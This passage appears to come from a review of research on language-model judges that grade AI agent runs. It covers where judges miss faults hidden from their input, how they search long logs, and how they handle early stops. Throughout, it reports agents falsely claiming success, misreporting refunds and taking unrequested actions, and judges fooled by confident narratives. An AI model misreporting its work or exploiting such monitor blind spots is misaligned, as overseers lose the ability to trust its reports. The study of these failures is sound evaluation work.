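Some of the hidden faults affect only the process, so a judge of outcomes could reasonably pass them. But in 75 of the 200 runs with an unchanged reply, the agent refunded the wrong amount while the reply stated the right one. The reply-only judge flagged 73% of these, and Δ was again zero. (This perfect concealment is partly a product of the simulation. When a real model ran the support desk, its replies stated the amount it had actually refunded.)

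A second judge used the same model but received the whole record and an instruction to check each step. It flagged all 200 runs with hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a Δ of +1.00. But it missed most of the invented promises, even though the prompt contained everything it needed to catch them. It caught an invented voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run.

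The two judges differed in their instructions as well as their inputs, so Mohammadi tested every combination. These are the values of Δ for the hidden faults:

| | Instruction: judge the reply | Instruction: check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Input: request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Input: all steps | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction could make up for the missing steps. But even with the steps, the judge that looked only for problems with the reply missed most of the repeated lookups and about a third of the invented products.

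The result for hidden faults applies to any fixed view, including the last five screenshots. If a fault leaves the judge's input unchanged, the expected Δ is zero for any judge model. So if a share q of faults change the input, Δ can't exceed q. When every failed run has a successful original, balanced accuracy equals (1 + Δ)/2, so it can't exceed (1 + q)/2. If 90% of faults changed the input in a 10-step run but only 60% did in a 100-step run, the maximum balanced accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%, even for a judge that never misread anything.

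Those two shares are invented, and someone would need to measure the real ones. Mohammadi's runs all have about six steps, so they show how missing evidence affects a judge but not how much evidence goes missing as runs get longer.

### Removing parts of the input

Sun and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by taking parts of the input away from judges on OSReward. They reran twelve of their judges with one component changed at a time:

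| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all reasoning and action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Last three screenshots instead of five | Under half a point | 5–7% |
| First screenshot plus the last two | Under half a point | 5–7% |

For comparison, rerunning a judge on the same input with some randomness in its sampling flips 6–9% of its verdicts. The changes to the screenshots flip no more than that, but removing the text clearly does. The loss from removing the text was several times larger on web tasks, where the text records what the agent typed and the last few screenshots often don't.

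Since a verdict is either right or wrong, the loss in accuracy must equal the share of verdicts that flipped from right to wrong minus the share that flipped from wrong to right. For the full text, that means about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. For the reasoning alone, the figures are about 7% and 5%. The agent's reasoning seems to mislead the judge almost as often as it helps, although some of these flips are probably noise.

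It's plausible that judges accept failed runs because they rely on the agent's narrative, as Sun and colleagues conclude, but the ablation doesn't establish this. If the narrative were the main cause, removing the reasoning should make judges catch more failures. We can't tell whether it did, because the published figures give only overall accuracy, not the separate changes in sensitivity and specificity.

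#### Would more screenshots help on long runs?

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16 for five judges. Accuracy moved up and down by two or three points with no trend. They attribute the drop in accuracy on OSWorld runs past 16 steps to judges being unable to confirm from the last five screenshots that a long task was completed, but if five screenshots were too few, sixteen would be expected to give better accuracy.

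The average may hide the effect. If a fifth of the runs were long and going from 5 to 16 screenshots raised accuracy by 10 points on those runs alone, overall accuracy would rise by only two points, which is within the observed variation. The sweep also used OSReward, not OSWorld, and stopped at 16 screenshots, the length beyond which the drop was reported, so no judge received a full set of screenshots for the runs that the explanation concerns.

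The missing evidence may also never have been on the screen, for example because the result was in a saved file. Or the judges may have had useful screenshots but ignored them in favour of the text. The sweep can't distinguish between these possibilities.

So the explanation is reasonable but untested. A direct test would judge each long OSWorld run three times, once with the last five screenshots, once with all of them, and once with a few that a person had picked as decisive. If only the hand-picked set improved accuracy, the problem would be that the judge fails to find the evidence even when it has access to it.

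#### The final page on AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues ran a smaller ablation with a GPT-4o mini judge. They always gave the judge the agent's actions and reasoning, and varied whether it also received the final page as an accessibility tree, a screenshot, both or neither. The specificities below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Final page | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
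|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshot | 81.7% | about 82% | 62.1% |
| Tree only | 86.1% | about 80% | 61.5% |
| Screenshot only | 78.3% | about 84% | 64.5% |
| Neither | 73.9% | about 83% | 60.7% |

A judge that saw no pages still did fairly well, which fits the finding that the text contributes most to accuracy. Without the page, the judge mainly missed more successes, recognising 218 of the 295 compared with 231 to 254 when it had the page in some form. The number of failures it accepted stayed in the same range, so this judge apparently became stricter when it had less evidence. The errors on long AgentRewardBench runs go in the same direction, though the effect here is much smaller.

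The judge was more lenient with both inputs than with the screenshot alone. It accepted 10 more successful runs and 20 more failed ones, and its balanced accuracy was marginally higher. Lù and colleagues instead say that the judge did worse with both inputs, and suggest that the extra information distracted it.

The experiment varied only the last page, so it reveals little about evidence from the middle of a run. NNetNav, which judges from a summary of every change between pages, can be roughly compared with one of the simpler judges, which used the same model (Llama 3.3 70B) but received only the last page. NNetNav recognised slightly more successes (243 against 233) but accepted about twice as many failures (220 against 111). Its rating scale and details missing from the summaries may each explain part of the difference.

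### What a judge should answer when it can't tell

Nearly all of these judges had to answer success or failure, even when the evidence supported neither. If 30 of 100 long runs can't be decided from the judge's input, and 10 of those 30 succeeded, a judge that passes undecidable runs will accept 20 failures, and a judge that fails them will reject 10 successes. If the undecidable share grows with run length, each judge will make its kind of error more often. This may partly explain why judges rejected successful long runs on AgentRewardBench and accepted failed long runs on OSWorld.

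Prompts differ on how the judge should treat missing evidence. Mohammadi told the reply-only judge that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure, but it still flagged a third of the clean runs. A prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) is stricter. It lets the judge first ask for more of the record, then requires it to pass the run only if the combined evidence supports doing so. Sun and colleagues told their judges to use all the available evidence but gave no general rule for when that isn't enough. Their judges rejected some successful runs whose final state didn't visibly confirm the result.

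Counting undecided runs as failures makes sense when developers will train an agent on the runs that the judge accepts, because accepting a failed run then does more damage than rejecting a successful one. It makes less sense for measuring a success rate, since counting undecided runs as either failures or successes introduces a bias. An alternative is to let the judge answer "cannot tell".

#### Whether judges use the option well

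The closest test comes from *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), in which a judge reviewed windows of one or more steps before the agent carried them out. The judge could accept a window, reject it, or defer to indicate that the available observations were not enough to decide. It never deferred on one-step windows. On retail tasks, it deferred more often when windows were longer, but it did not become more reliable on the windows it decided. Of the faultless windows it decided, it wrongly rejected 16.1% at a length of one step and 75.0% at eight.

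The option therefore didn't remove the judge's bias, at least on those tasks. On AppWorld, a second set of tasks, the judge deferred on 17.5% to 29.0% of faultless windows of two or more steps, with no steady increase. Reviewing planned steps differs from judging a finished run, so these rates may not apply to finished runs.

A judge may also fail to abstain when it should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests language models on questions that have no answer as posed, including maths problems without the necessary context, and finds that reasoning models often fail to abstain. Stated confidence doesn't reliably fall when evidence is missing, so a developer can't depend on treating low confidence as an abstention. In Mohammadi's test, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 25 percentage points for the judge that saw only the reply and 3 for the judge that checked each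 step.

#### How to score abstentions

Even judges without a "cannot tell" option sometimes return no usable verdict, and evaluators handle these cases differently. Mohammadi's software would count an unreadable response as a pass, though none occurred. Sun and colleagues count an unscored run as an error when they compute accuracy but leave it out of sensitivity and specificity. In *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long agent runs, a second model reviews some of the first judge's labels, and if the review produces no verdict, the original label stands.

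Leaving out the runs a judge doesn't answer can make it look more accurate than it is. When Sun and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy appeared to rise from 77.1% to 81.7%, a gain of 4.6 points. But the reasoning version rejected about 6% of the inputs, and on the runs that both versions scored, the gain was only 2.8 points. If the 81.7% covers only the scored runs, the original version was right on only about half of the runs that the reasoning version rejected, which means those runs were unusually hard.

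An invented example shows what a fair report needs. A judge with a "cannot tell" option reviews 100 long runs:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 12 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Truly failed | 5 | 50 | 15 | 70 |

On the runs the judge decided, its sensitivity is 12/15 (0.80) and its specificity is 50/55 (0.91), but it decided only half of the successes. Its success rate on decided runs is 17/70 (24%), when the true rate is 30%, partly because it abstained more often on successes than on failures. Counting every abstention as a failure gives 17%, and counting every one as a success gives 47%. Anyone publishing a success rate from this judge should give that range or have people label the 30 undecided runs.

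Reports should therefore give the share of runs the judge decided alongside its accuracy on those runs, separately for successes and failures and for short and long runs. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests whether records contain enough evidence to answer questions about an agent's decisions. It similarly requires anyone who adds a language model to judge sufficiency to report the model's rate of disagreement or abstention and how much its answers vary when repeated.

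A single score can account for both errors and abstentions if it sets a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses c points. If a judge is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so the judge should answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 4, it should abstain below 80% confidence. Plain accuracy that counts abstentions as errors is equivalent to setting c = 0, which rewards guessing on every run. Scoring only the runs the judge decides rewards it for answering only the easiest ones.

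## Finding the decisive evidence in a long record

A judge that receives the whole trajectory has all the recorded evidence, but it has to find the part that decides the verdict. In a run of 150 steps, that part may be one wrong number that the agent typed at step 40 and never corrected. The judge can fail the run on that step alone, but to pass a run it has to rule out any such error, which takes more checking as the run gets longer.

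Some researchers have tested the search separately from the verdict, by telling a model that a run failed and asking where it went wrong.

### Locating the error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs. In each run, a team of agents took turns working on a question. One agent might browse the web, for example, and another might read files. The judge must name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

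An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the original trajectory, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the version with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Three experts located these steps by reading the logs, which took each of them 23 to 31 hours.

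Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the complete log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one further step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and so on until one step is left.

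In these results, the judge did not know the correct answer to the question. The short logs come from automatically generated teams and have at most 10 steps. The long ones come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

| | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
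| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading everything at once was clearly the best way to identify the agent, which makes sense because the judge has to compare what several agents did over the whole run.

Step-by-step reading did better at naming the step with the error, but the evidence is weak. On the long logs, 8.8% is about five logs and 3.5% is about two. On the short logs, all three methods did worse than a random guess. The advantage is much clearer when the judge also has the correct answer to the question. With the answer, step-by-step reading found 25.5% of the errors in the short logs, while reading all at once found 12.5%.

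On the long logs, the judge chose a step within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with 33.6% when it read step by step.

#### Accuracy by log length

Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five bands by length, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130. All three methods were less accurate on longer logs, and in the longest band their accuracy at finding the right step was close to 0%.

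That decline is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each method found the right step in only a handful of the 58 long logs, so one or two logs can change the accuracy of a whole band. A random guess is also less likely to be right on a longer log, with a chance of one in 10 on a 10-step log and one in 110 on a 110-step log. Accuracy at naming the agent is more informative because the team has the same five agents however long the log is. That accuracy also fell, though less steeply.

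Step-by-step accuracy fell the most sharply. We would expect this because the judge stops at the first step it flags, so it can find the error only if it flags none of the sound steps before it. Suppose it never misses a real error but wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. It would then find an error at step 10 with probability 0.98⁹, or 83%, and an error at step 60 with probability 0.98⁵⁹, or 30%.

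#### Newer models

Reasoning models from around the time of the study were not reliably better. On the long logs, OpenAI's o1 found 13.8% of the steps when reading step by step, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1 found 6.9%.

More recent models have improved. In *LongRCA Bench*, a different team (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on all 184 Who&When logs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the logs, compared with a best average of 14.2% for GPT-4o. But the median log has only 10 steps, so much of this improvement may have come from short logs.

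### Longer logs and disagreement between people

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The tasks cover software repair, command-line work, travel planning, customer services and websites. The judge has to find the root cause, which is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run. The median number of steps after the root cause is 48, and 28.4% of runs have more than 100.

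In one run, a team of agents planned a trip on a budget. At step 73, the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as two-night totals. Later agents used these figures and checked the budget several times. They found and fixed a separate mistake in the cost of food and activities, but left the accommodation total unchanged. To a judge reading the final checks, the team appears to have verified its work. To find the mistake, the judge has to trace the price back to the step where it entered the plan.

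People find this difficult too. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. For 294 of the runs, at least two students worked independently, which gives 310 pairs of labels:

| Agreement between two annotators | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same agent | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

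Most of these disagreements were about more than the exact boundary of one mistake. The median gap between two annotators' steps was zero when they blamed the same agent but 42 when they blamed different agents, apparently because they had settled on different errors or disagreed about which error mattered. Experts resolved the conflicts for the final labels and removed 60 runs that remained ambiguous or had poor labels. Even so, a judge that disagrees with the reference step may have found a real error.

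#### What the models found

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the share of root causes found fell steeply after the shortest group:

| Steps in the log | Runs | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 13.4% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The shortest and longest groups also contain largely different tasks, because website and service runs average under 60 steps, travel planning runs about 166, and software repair runs 287.

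Comparing only travel-planning logs avoids this problem. When the judge read the whole log at once, it found 10.1% of the root causes in the third of logs with the least text and 1.3% in the third with the most. With about 230 runs in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy dropped similarly on service tasks, but on website tasks it was highest in the middle group. The number of steps after the root cause had no consistent effect. On at least some kinds of task, the amount of text to search seems to matter more than how long ago the error happened.

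Stronger models help only somewhat. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the root causes when it read the log all at once and 13.0% when it read step by step. Three of the other four models also did slightly better reading all at once. Who&When found that reading step by step did better, so it isn't a dependable way to find the root cause.

These scores aren't a direct measure of how accurate verdicts are. A judge can correctly fail a run because of a later error, or for a slightly wrong reason, so reaching the right verdict should be easier than locating the error. On the other hand, the judge in these tests knew that every run had failed, while a judge deciding whether a run succeeded doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

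### Near misses in long recordings

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested verdicts on runs of about this length. Its benchmark uses 166 hours of recordings of people, not agents, working on Windows, macOS and Linux. The median item has 121 steps, one in ten has more than 186, and the longest has 358. Most tasks involve two applications.

An annotator wrote two closely related instructions, A and B, and carried out both. The recording of A is a success when paired with instruction A and a failure when paired with instruction B, which asked for something slightly different. The same applies to the recording of B, so each pair of instructions can supply two successes and two failures.

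Reviewers then checked the labels. They kept all 850 swapped combinations as failures but dropped 327 of the 850 matched ones because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, which left 523 successes. Even when a person has followed an instruction, it can be hard to establish from the recording that the result meets every requirement.

The swap also means that a judge can't do well just by treating loops and detours as signs of failure. In AgentHorizon, the same recording, with the same length and detours, can be a success under one instruction and a failure under another. When Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, judged recordings without seeing the instruction, it accepted 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped ones.

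#### The triangle and the pentagon

In one recording, a person makes a logo in Inkscape, a drawing program, and finishes it in GIMP, an image editor. The instruction is to include a triangular accent, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it, exports it and adds it to the final image, across 115 steps.

The work follows the instruction except that the shape is a pentagon instead of a triangle. A judge that only checks whether each stage took place will miss this, because the person did draw an accent, choose the right colour and export the file. To catch the failure, the judge has to compare the shape on the canvas with the word "triangular". The final image still shows the pentagon, so the judge doesn't have to find one particular screenshot.

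Other failures leave less evidence. In one task with the project-management tool Trello and the messaging app Slack, the agent completed the requested work but also posted to a channel that reaches all staff, without being asked. A judge that checks only for the requested results would miss the extra post. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark, the end state is rarely enough to judge a run. One judge that received only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1% balanced accuracy, about the same as chance.

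When a run failed because of an unwanted side effect, the judges rarely identified the reason. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the right category in 24.1% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 12.1%. A rejection under the wrong category counts as a miss here, so the total share of these runs that the judges rejected may be much higher.

#### Does length make these runs hard?

In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues report how long the runs are but not how accuracy changes with the number of steps. The closest thing to a breakdown is their division of the benchmark by difficulty. Three open models each judged every item eight times, and an item went into the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. The hard set has 528 items and the easy set 683. (Another 162 are for developing judges.)

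The median length is 122 steps in the hard set and 118 in the easy set. Among runs this long, a few more steps evidently made little difference to whether a judge succeeded. How subtly the two instructions differed probably mattered more. Length could still reduce accuracy, but there are too few short runs to tell. The released data include the length of every run, so researchers could check whether accuracy declines between, say, 50 and 250 steps.

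### Direct and agentic judges on the same runs

In AgentHorizon, a direct judge received up to 300 screenshots and their actions in a single request. An agentic judge received the file locations and had to open the action log and screenshots itself. It worked inside a harness, the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context. For example, GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex, and the Qwen models used OpenCode.

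These are the results on the hard set, with the direct judge's figure before each arrow and the agentic judge's after it:

| Judge model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% | 68.6% → 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% | 77.4% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% → 67.4% | 47.2% → 71.1% | 66.5% → 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% | 77.6% → 70.4% |
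| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 95.2% → 77.1% | 43.9% → 52.2% | 69.5% → 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% | 60.1% → 46.8% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.3 points and became the best judge in the study, while Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7.2. Two smaller models not in the table scored close to chance either way. With 528 runs, differences of two or three points could be noise, so only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited.

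Both Qwen models and GPT-5.4 mini became stricter as agentic judges, a more regular change than balanced accuracy shows. Each lost about 18 points of sensitivity, while the share of failures it caught rose by 4 to 24 points. GPT-5.5 was the only model in the table to improve on both measures.

In earlier benchmarks, judges mostly rejected long successes on AgentRewardBench but accepted long failures on OSWorld. Both patterns appear in the table, where every judge saw the same runs. As a direct judge, GPT-5.5 rejected 44% of the successes and accepted 19% of the failures. Qwen 3.6 27B rejected only 6% of the successes but accepted 39% of the failures. Which error a judge tends to make on long runs therefore depends partly on the model and, for some models, on whether it has tools.

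#### Why this doesn't isolate the effect of tools

The direct judges and the judges with tools received different images. To fit a whole run into one request, the researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 × 332 pixels for the direct judges. For some models, including both Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they also combined four consecutive screenshots into one image. GPT-5.5 received separate but small screenshots as a direct judge, so some of its gain with tools may have come from being able to read the text on the screen. Image quality can't explain why Qwen got worse with tools, since its direct version did better even with the combined images.

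The harness also makes a large difference. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode. Testing only one harness could therefore have made tools look either harmless or very harmful to Qwen's performance, depending on the harness. Still, GPT-5.5 did better than its direct version in every harness that Lù and colleagues tried, while Qwen always did worse than its own.

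The choice of hard items could also have favoured direct judges. The three models that sorted the items, including an older Qwen model, worked as agentic judges, so the hard set consists of runs that agentic judges tended to get wrong. The same selection should favour agentic judges on the easy set, but Qwen 3.6 27B still did slightly better there as a direct judge (96.0% compared with 93.6%). GPT-5.5 again did better with tools (92.6% compared with 84.4%). The selection may therefore have exaggerated Qwen's loss from using tools, but it probably didn't cause it.

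#### How much of the run an agentic judge reads

GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30, Qwen 3.6 27B six and Gemma 4 31B one. A judge that opened six of 121 screenshots at random would see any particular one only 5% of the time, so it has to use the action log to decide which ones to open.

This may be why Qwen's sensitivity fell. If the judge doesn't open the screenshot that confirms a requirement, it may treat the requirement as unmet. But opening more screenshots is not enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened about as many as Claude Opus 4.7 but scored 52.2% on the hard set, compared with 76.0% for Opus.

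Agentic judging is expensive for a model but cheap compared with human review. GPT-5.5 used about 514,000 input tokens per run and cost $0.40, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.62 per run and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.66. The first round of human review took an average of 1.7 hours per recording.

### Inspecting the environment

An agentic judge that can only search the trajectory is limited to what the recording captured. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gave judges access to the environment. The benchmark has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state. The judge could then open the finished spreadsheet or query the database instead of inferring the result from screenshots and actions.

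The measure is F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity S as 2PS/(P + S). With tools that gave access to the environment, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger and more expensive model, scored 75.1 without tools, so DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook it and GPT-5-mini came within 2.7 points.

F1 needs some care, because it gives no credit for correctly rejecting failures. Half of the runs on office tasks succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, for an F1 of 67. GPT-5-mini without tools scored below that on all three office programs. Sensitivity and specificity give a better idea of what changed when it got tools:

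| GPT-5-mini, without → with tools | Runs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 42 | 33.3% → 71.4% | 85.7% → 84.1% |
| Word | 24 | 44.5% → 72.2% | 61.1% → 72.2% |
| Excel | 38 | 64.9% → 75.4% | 63.2% → 91.2% |

On PowerPoint tasks, the whole gain came from accepting more of the successful runs. Without access to the file, the judge had rejected two-thirds of them. On Excel tasks, the larger change was in how many failures it caught. The samples are small, but the pattern fits a judge that had been guessing at results it couldn't see, in different ways for the two programs.

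For AJ-Bench's office tasks, Shi and colleagues chose some successful runs with many steps and some failed runs with few, so that a judge couldn't use length as a clue. They don't report accuracy separately for long and short runs. In principle, inspecting the final state should help most when runs are long, because opening a finished document takes the same work however many steps produced it. It helps less when the verdict depends on something the agent did along the way, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

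A judge with access to the evidence could still reach the wrong verdict. When Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on file tasks, they found that the judge misread what a tool returned in about 56% of cases, reasoned badly from correct evidence in another 37%, and failed to use the right tool in only about 7%. In one case, an agent was told to find all files with duplicate contents and move them to a new folder, but it left one copy of each file behind. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies, and considered a stricter reading of the instruction under which the run would fail, but passed it anyway.

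Tools can also make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged search and PowerPoint tasks better with tools, but its F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

Rebuilding the environment is the main cost. Each office run needed its own cloud computer, and Shi and colleagues tested only a few models with tools because of the expense. They also had to leave out tasks whose final state varied when they replayed the actions. The need for repeatable results excludes many realistic tasks. A judge can't replay a flight booking or a sent email just to check it, so it would need access to the real account soon after the run, before anything else changed.

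### Dividing the record into parts

A cheaper approach is to keep the recorded evidence but give it to the judge in smaller pieces. The judge may then miss connections between the pieces.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) compared judging the whole trajectory with judging each screenshot separately, using a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and runs of up to 50 steps. The main judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, read the whole trajectory and agreed with human annotators on 89% of 128 runs, with a kappa of 0.77. Judging each screenshot separately made the judge more lenient but no better at telling successes from failures.

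The tasks suggest a likely reason. In one, the agent has to find a restaurant order in a food app, the matching charge in a banking app and the receipt in an email, and then write a note about any difference in price. Each screenshot can look correct by itself, but the judge has to compare several of them to tell whether the note is right.

In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues designed a method that tries to keep these connections. It works in stages:

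1. Software cuts the log into segments, and a model summarises each one and lists the steps that may have contributed to the failure.
2. The model groups the summaries into phases, according to which part of the task the agents were working on.
3. Software retrieves the original text of up to 80 of the listed steps, and adds earlier instructions from one agent to another that may have led to them.
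4. The model reads this collection and decides whether each error began at that step or was already present in the instruction.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this method found 24.1% of the root causes, compared with 7.6% for reading the log all at once and 13.2% for the best of the other methods. It was also less sensitive to length, finding 34.8% in the shortest group of logs and between 18.5% and 23.6% in each of the others, with no further decline as the logs grew. Much of the loss of accuracy on long logs therefore depends on how the judge searches them.

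The method benefits from the instructions that agents pass to each other, which some logs record. In a smaller test, leaving these instructions out lowered accuracy by 26.8 points when the root cause was in one of them and made no difference otherwise. Logs from a single agent don't contain such instructions.

Results also varied between identical runs of the method. Three repetitions on the same 30 logs scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two of them chose the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

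Dividing the record usually takes more requests and more tokens. The staged method needs one request per segment and at least two more. On the long Who&When logs, reading step by step used about 88,000 tokens per log, five times as many as reading all at once. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods on that dataset, having the judge first name the agent from the whole log and then check only that agent's steps. This raised the share of steps it found to 12.3%, but used 149,000 tokens.

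Better retrieval may not improve the final answer much. To test the staged method, the LongRCA researchers replaced its selected steps with the same number of evenly spaced ones. The steps retrieved in the third stage then included the root cause 31.5 percentage points less often, but final accuracy fell by only 6 points, from 28% to 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. In many of the runs where the selection included the right step, the model was given that step's original text and still chose another.

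## Runs that stop early or are cut off

An agent can stop before its task is done, or software can stop it. Either way, the judge gets a record that may not settle whether the agent succeeded. In the Pixel task, where the agent has to post an offer under a listing, this can happen in four ways:

| How the record ends | Correct verdict on the outcome | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent types the offer, doesn't submit it, and says that it is posted | Failure | Accepting the claim |
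| The site demands a login, and the agent reports that it can't continue | Failure | Giving credit for a sensible attempt |
| The step budget runs out or the browser crashes | Depends on whether the offer was already posted | Rejecting a finished run |
| The agent posts the offer, but the judge receives only the first few steps | Success | Rejecting the run |

Researchers have measured how judges handle false successes in some detail. For the other endings, the evidence is thinner.

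An agent that openly gives up has not always failed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user wants the price of a window seat on certain AirAsia flights, and asks the agent to say so if there are no flights. If there are none, saying so completes the task. But if a login wall stops the agent from reaching an available flight, the outcome is a failure, however sensibly the agent behaved. Rosset and colleagues give such a run full marks for process and fail it on outcome. A judge that doesn't separate process from outcome may accept the run.

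Whether a judge scores process or outcome can make a large difference to a success rate. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' verifier passed 63.5% of GPT-5's runs on process but only 39.9% on outcome. Blocked runs probably account for only part of the gap, since a run can also lose a few points and still pass on process.

When a run crashes, the agent may not be at fault. Sun and colleagues removed runs with frozen software or network failures before labelling, so that failures in OSReward are caused by the agent. Developers who don't want to discard such runs should repeat them instead of having a judge evaluate them.

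When the judge receives only part of a finished run, as when *BabelJudge* cuts runs at the midpoint, the correct verdict is still the one for the complete run. But unless the prompt mentions the cut, the agent will appear to have stopped there.

### What agents report when they fail

How often each ending occurs depends on the agent. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code that controls a robot, and they end an attempt by sending a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A separate program checks the result. Three agent configurations made 75 attempts each, and their failed attempts ended like this:

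| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

(The last row is the remainder after subtracting the two kinds of claim.) A judge that treated every claim as true would accept 15% of one agent's failures and 34% of another's. So a judge's specificity measured on one agent may not hold for another, even on the same tasks.

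False successes can be far more common than this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, where a program checks the databases afterwards. Among agents that explicitly signaled completion, 75.8% of failures were false successes.

Many of these agents are far from finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tracks the progress of embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, at every step. Across ten models, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes agents on AppWorld that look things up, change nothing, and then say they are done.

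When an agent stops early and falsely claims success, a judge should be able to catch the error from the action log, since it contains no action that could have completed the task. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judges accept these runs anyway because they treat the confident closing message as evidence. False successes were also more frequent on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration, so judges can make this mistake even on quite short runs.

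### Incomplete tasks in OSReward

OSReward gives the most detailed breakdown of judges' mistakes. Sun and colleagues had a model sort the wrong verdicts of 27 judges into six types, and people checked its work. In three of the types, the judge accepted a run in which the task was incomplete, the agent took a wrong action that looked plausible, or an error midway left no trace at the end. In the other three, the judge rejected a successful run because of an unexpected route, a detour or an unclear final state.

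Judges made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors, and the other two types of wrong acceptance made up only about 8%. Accepting an incomplete task was also every judge's most common mistake, making up at least 48% of each judge's errors.

In one example, the instruction required the agent to run `git status`, a command that lists changed files. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made the run look complete. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a technical drawing, then ended the run by successfully saving the incorrect drawing.

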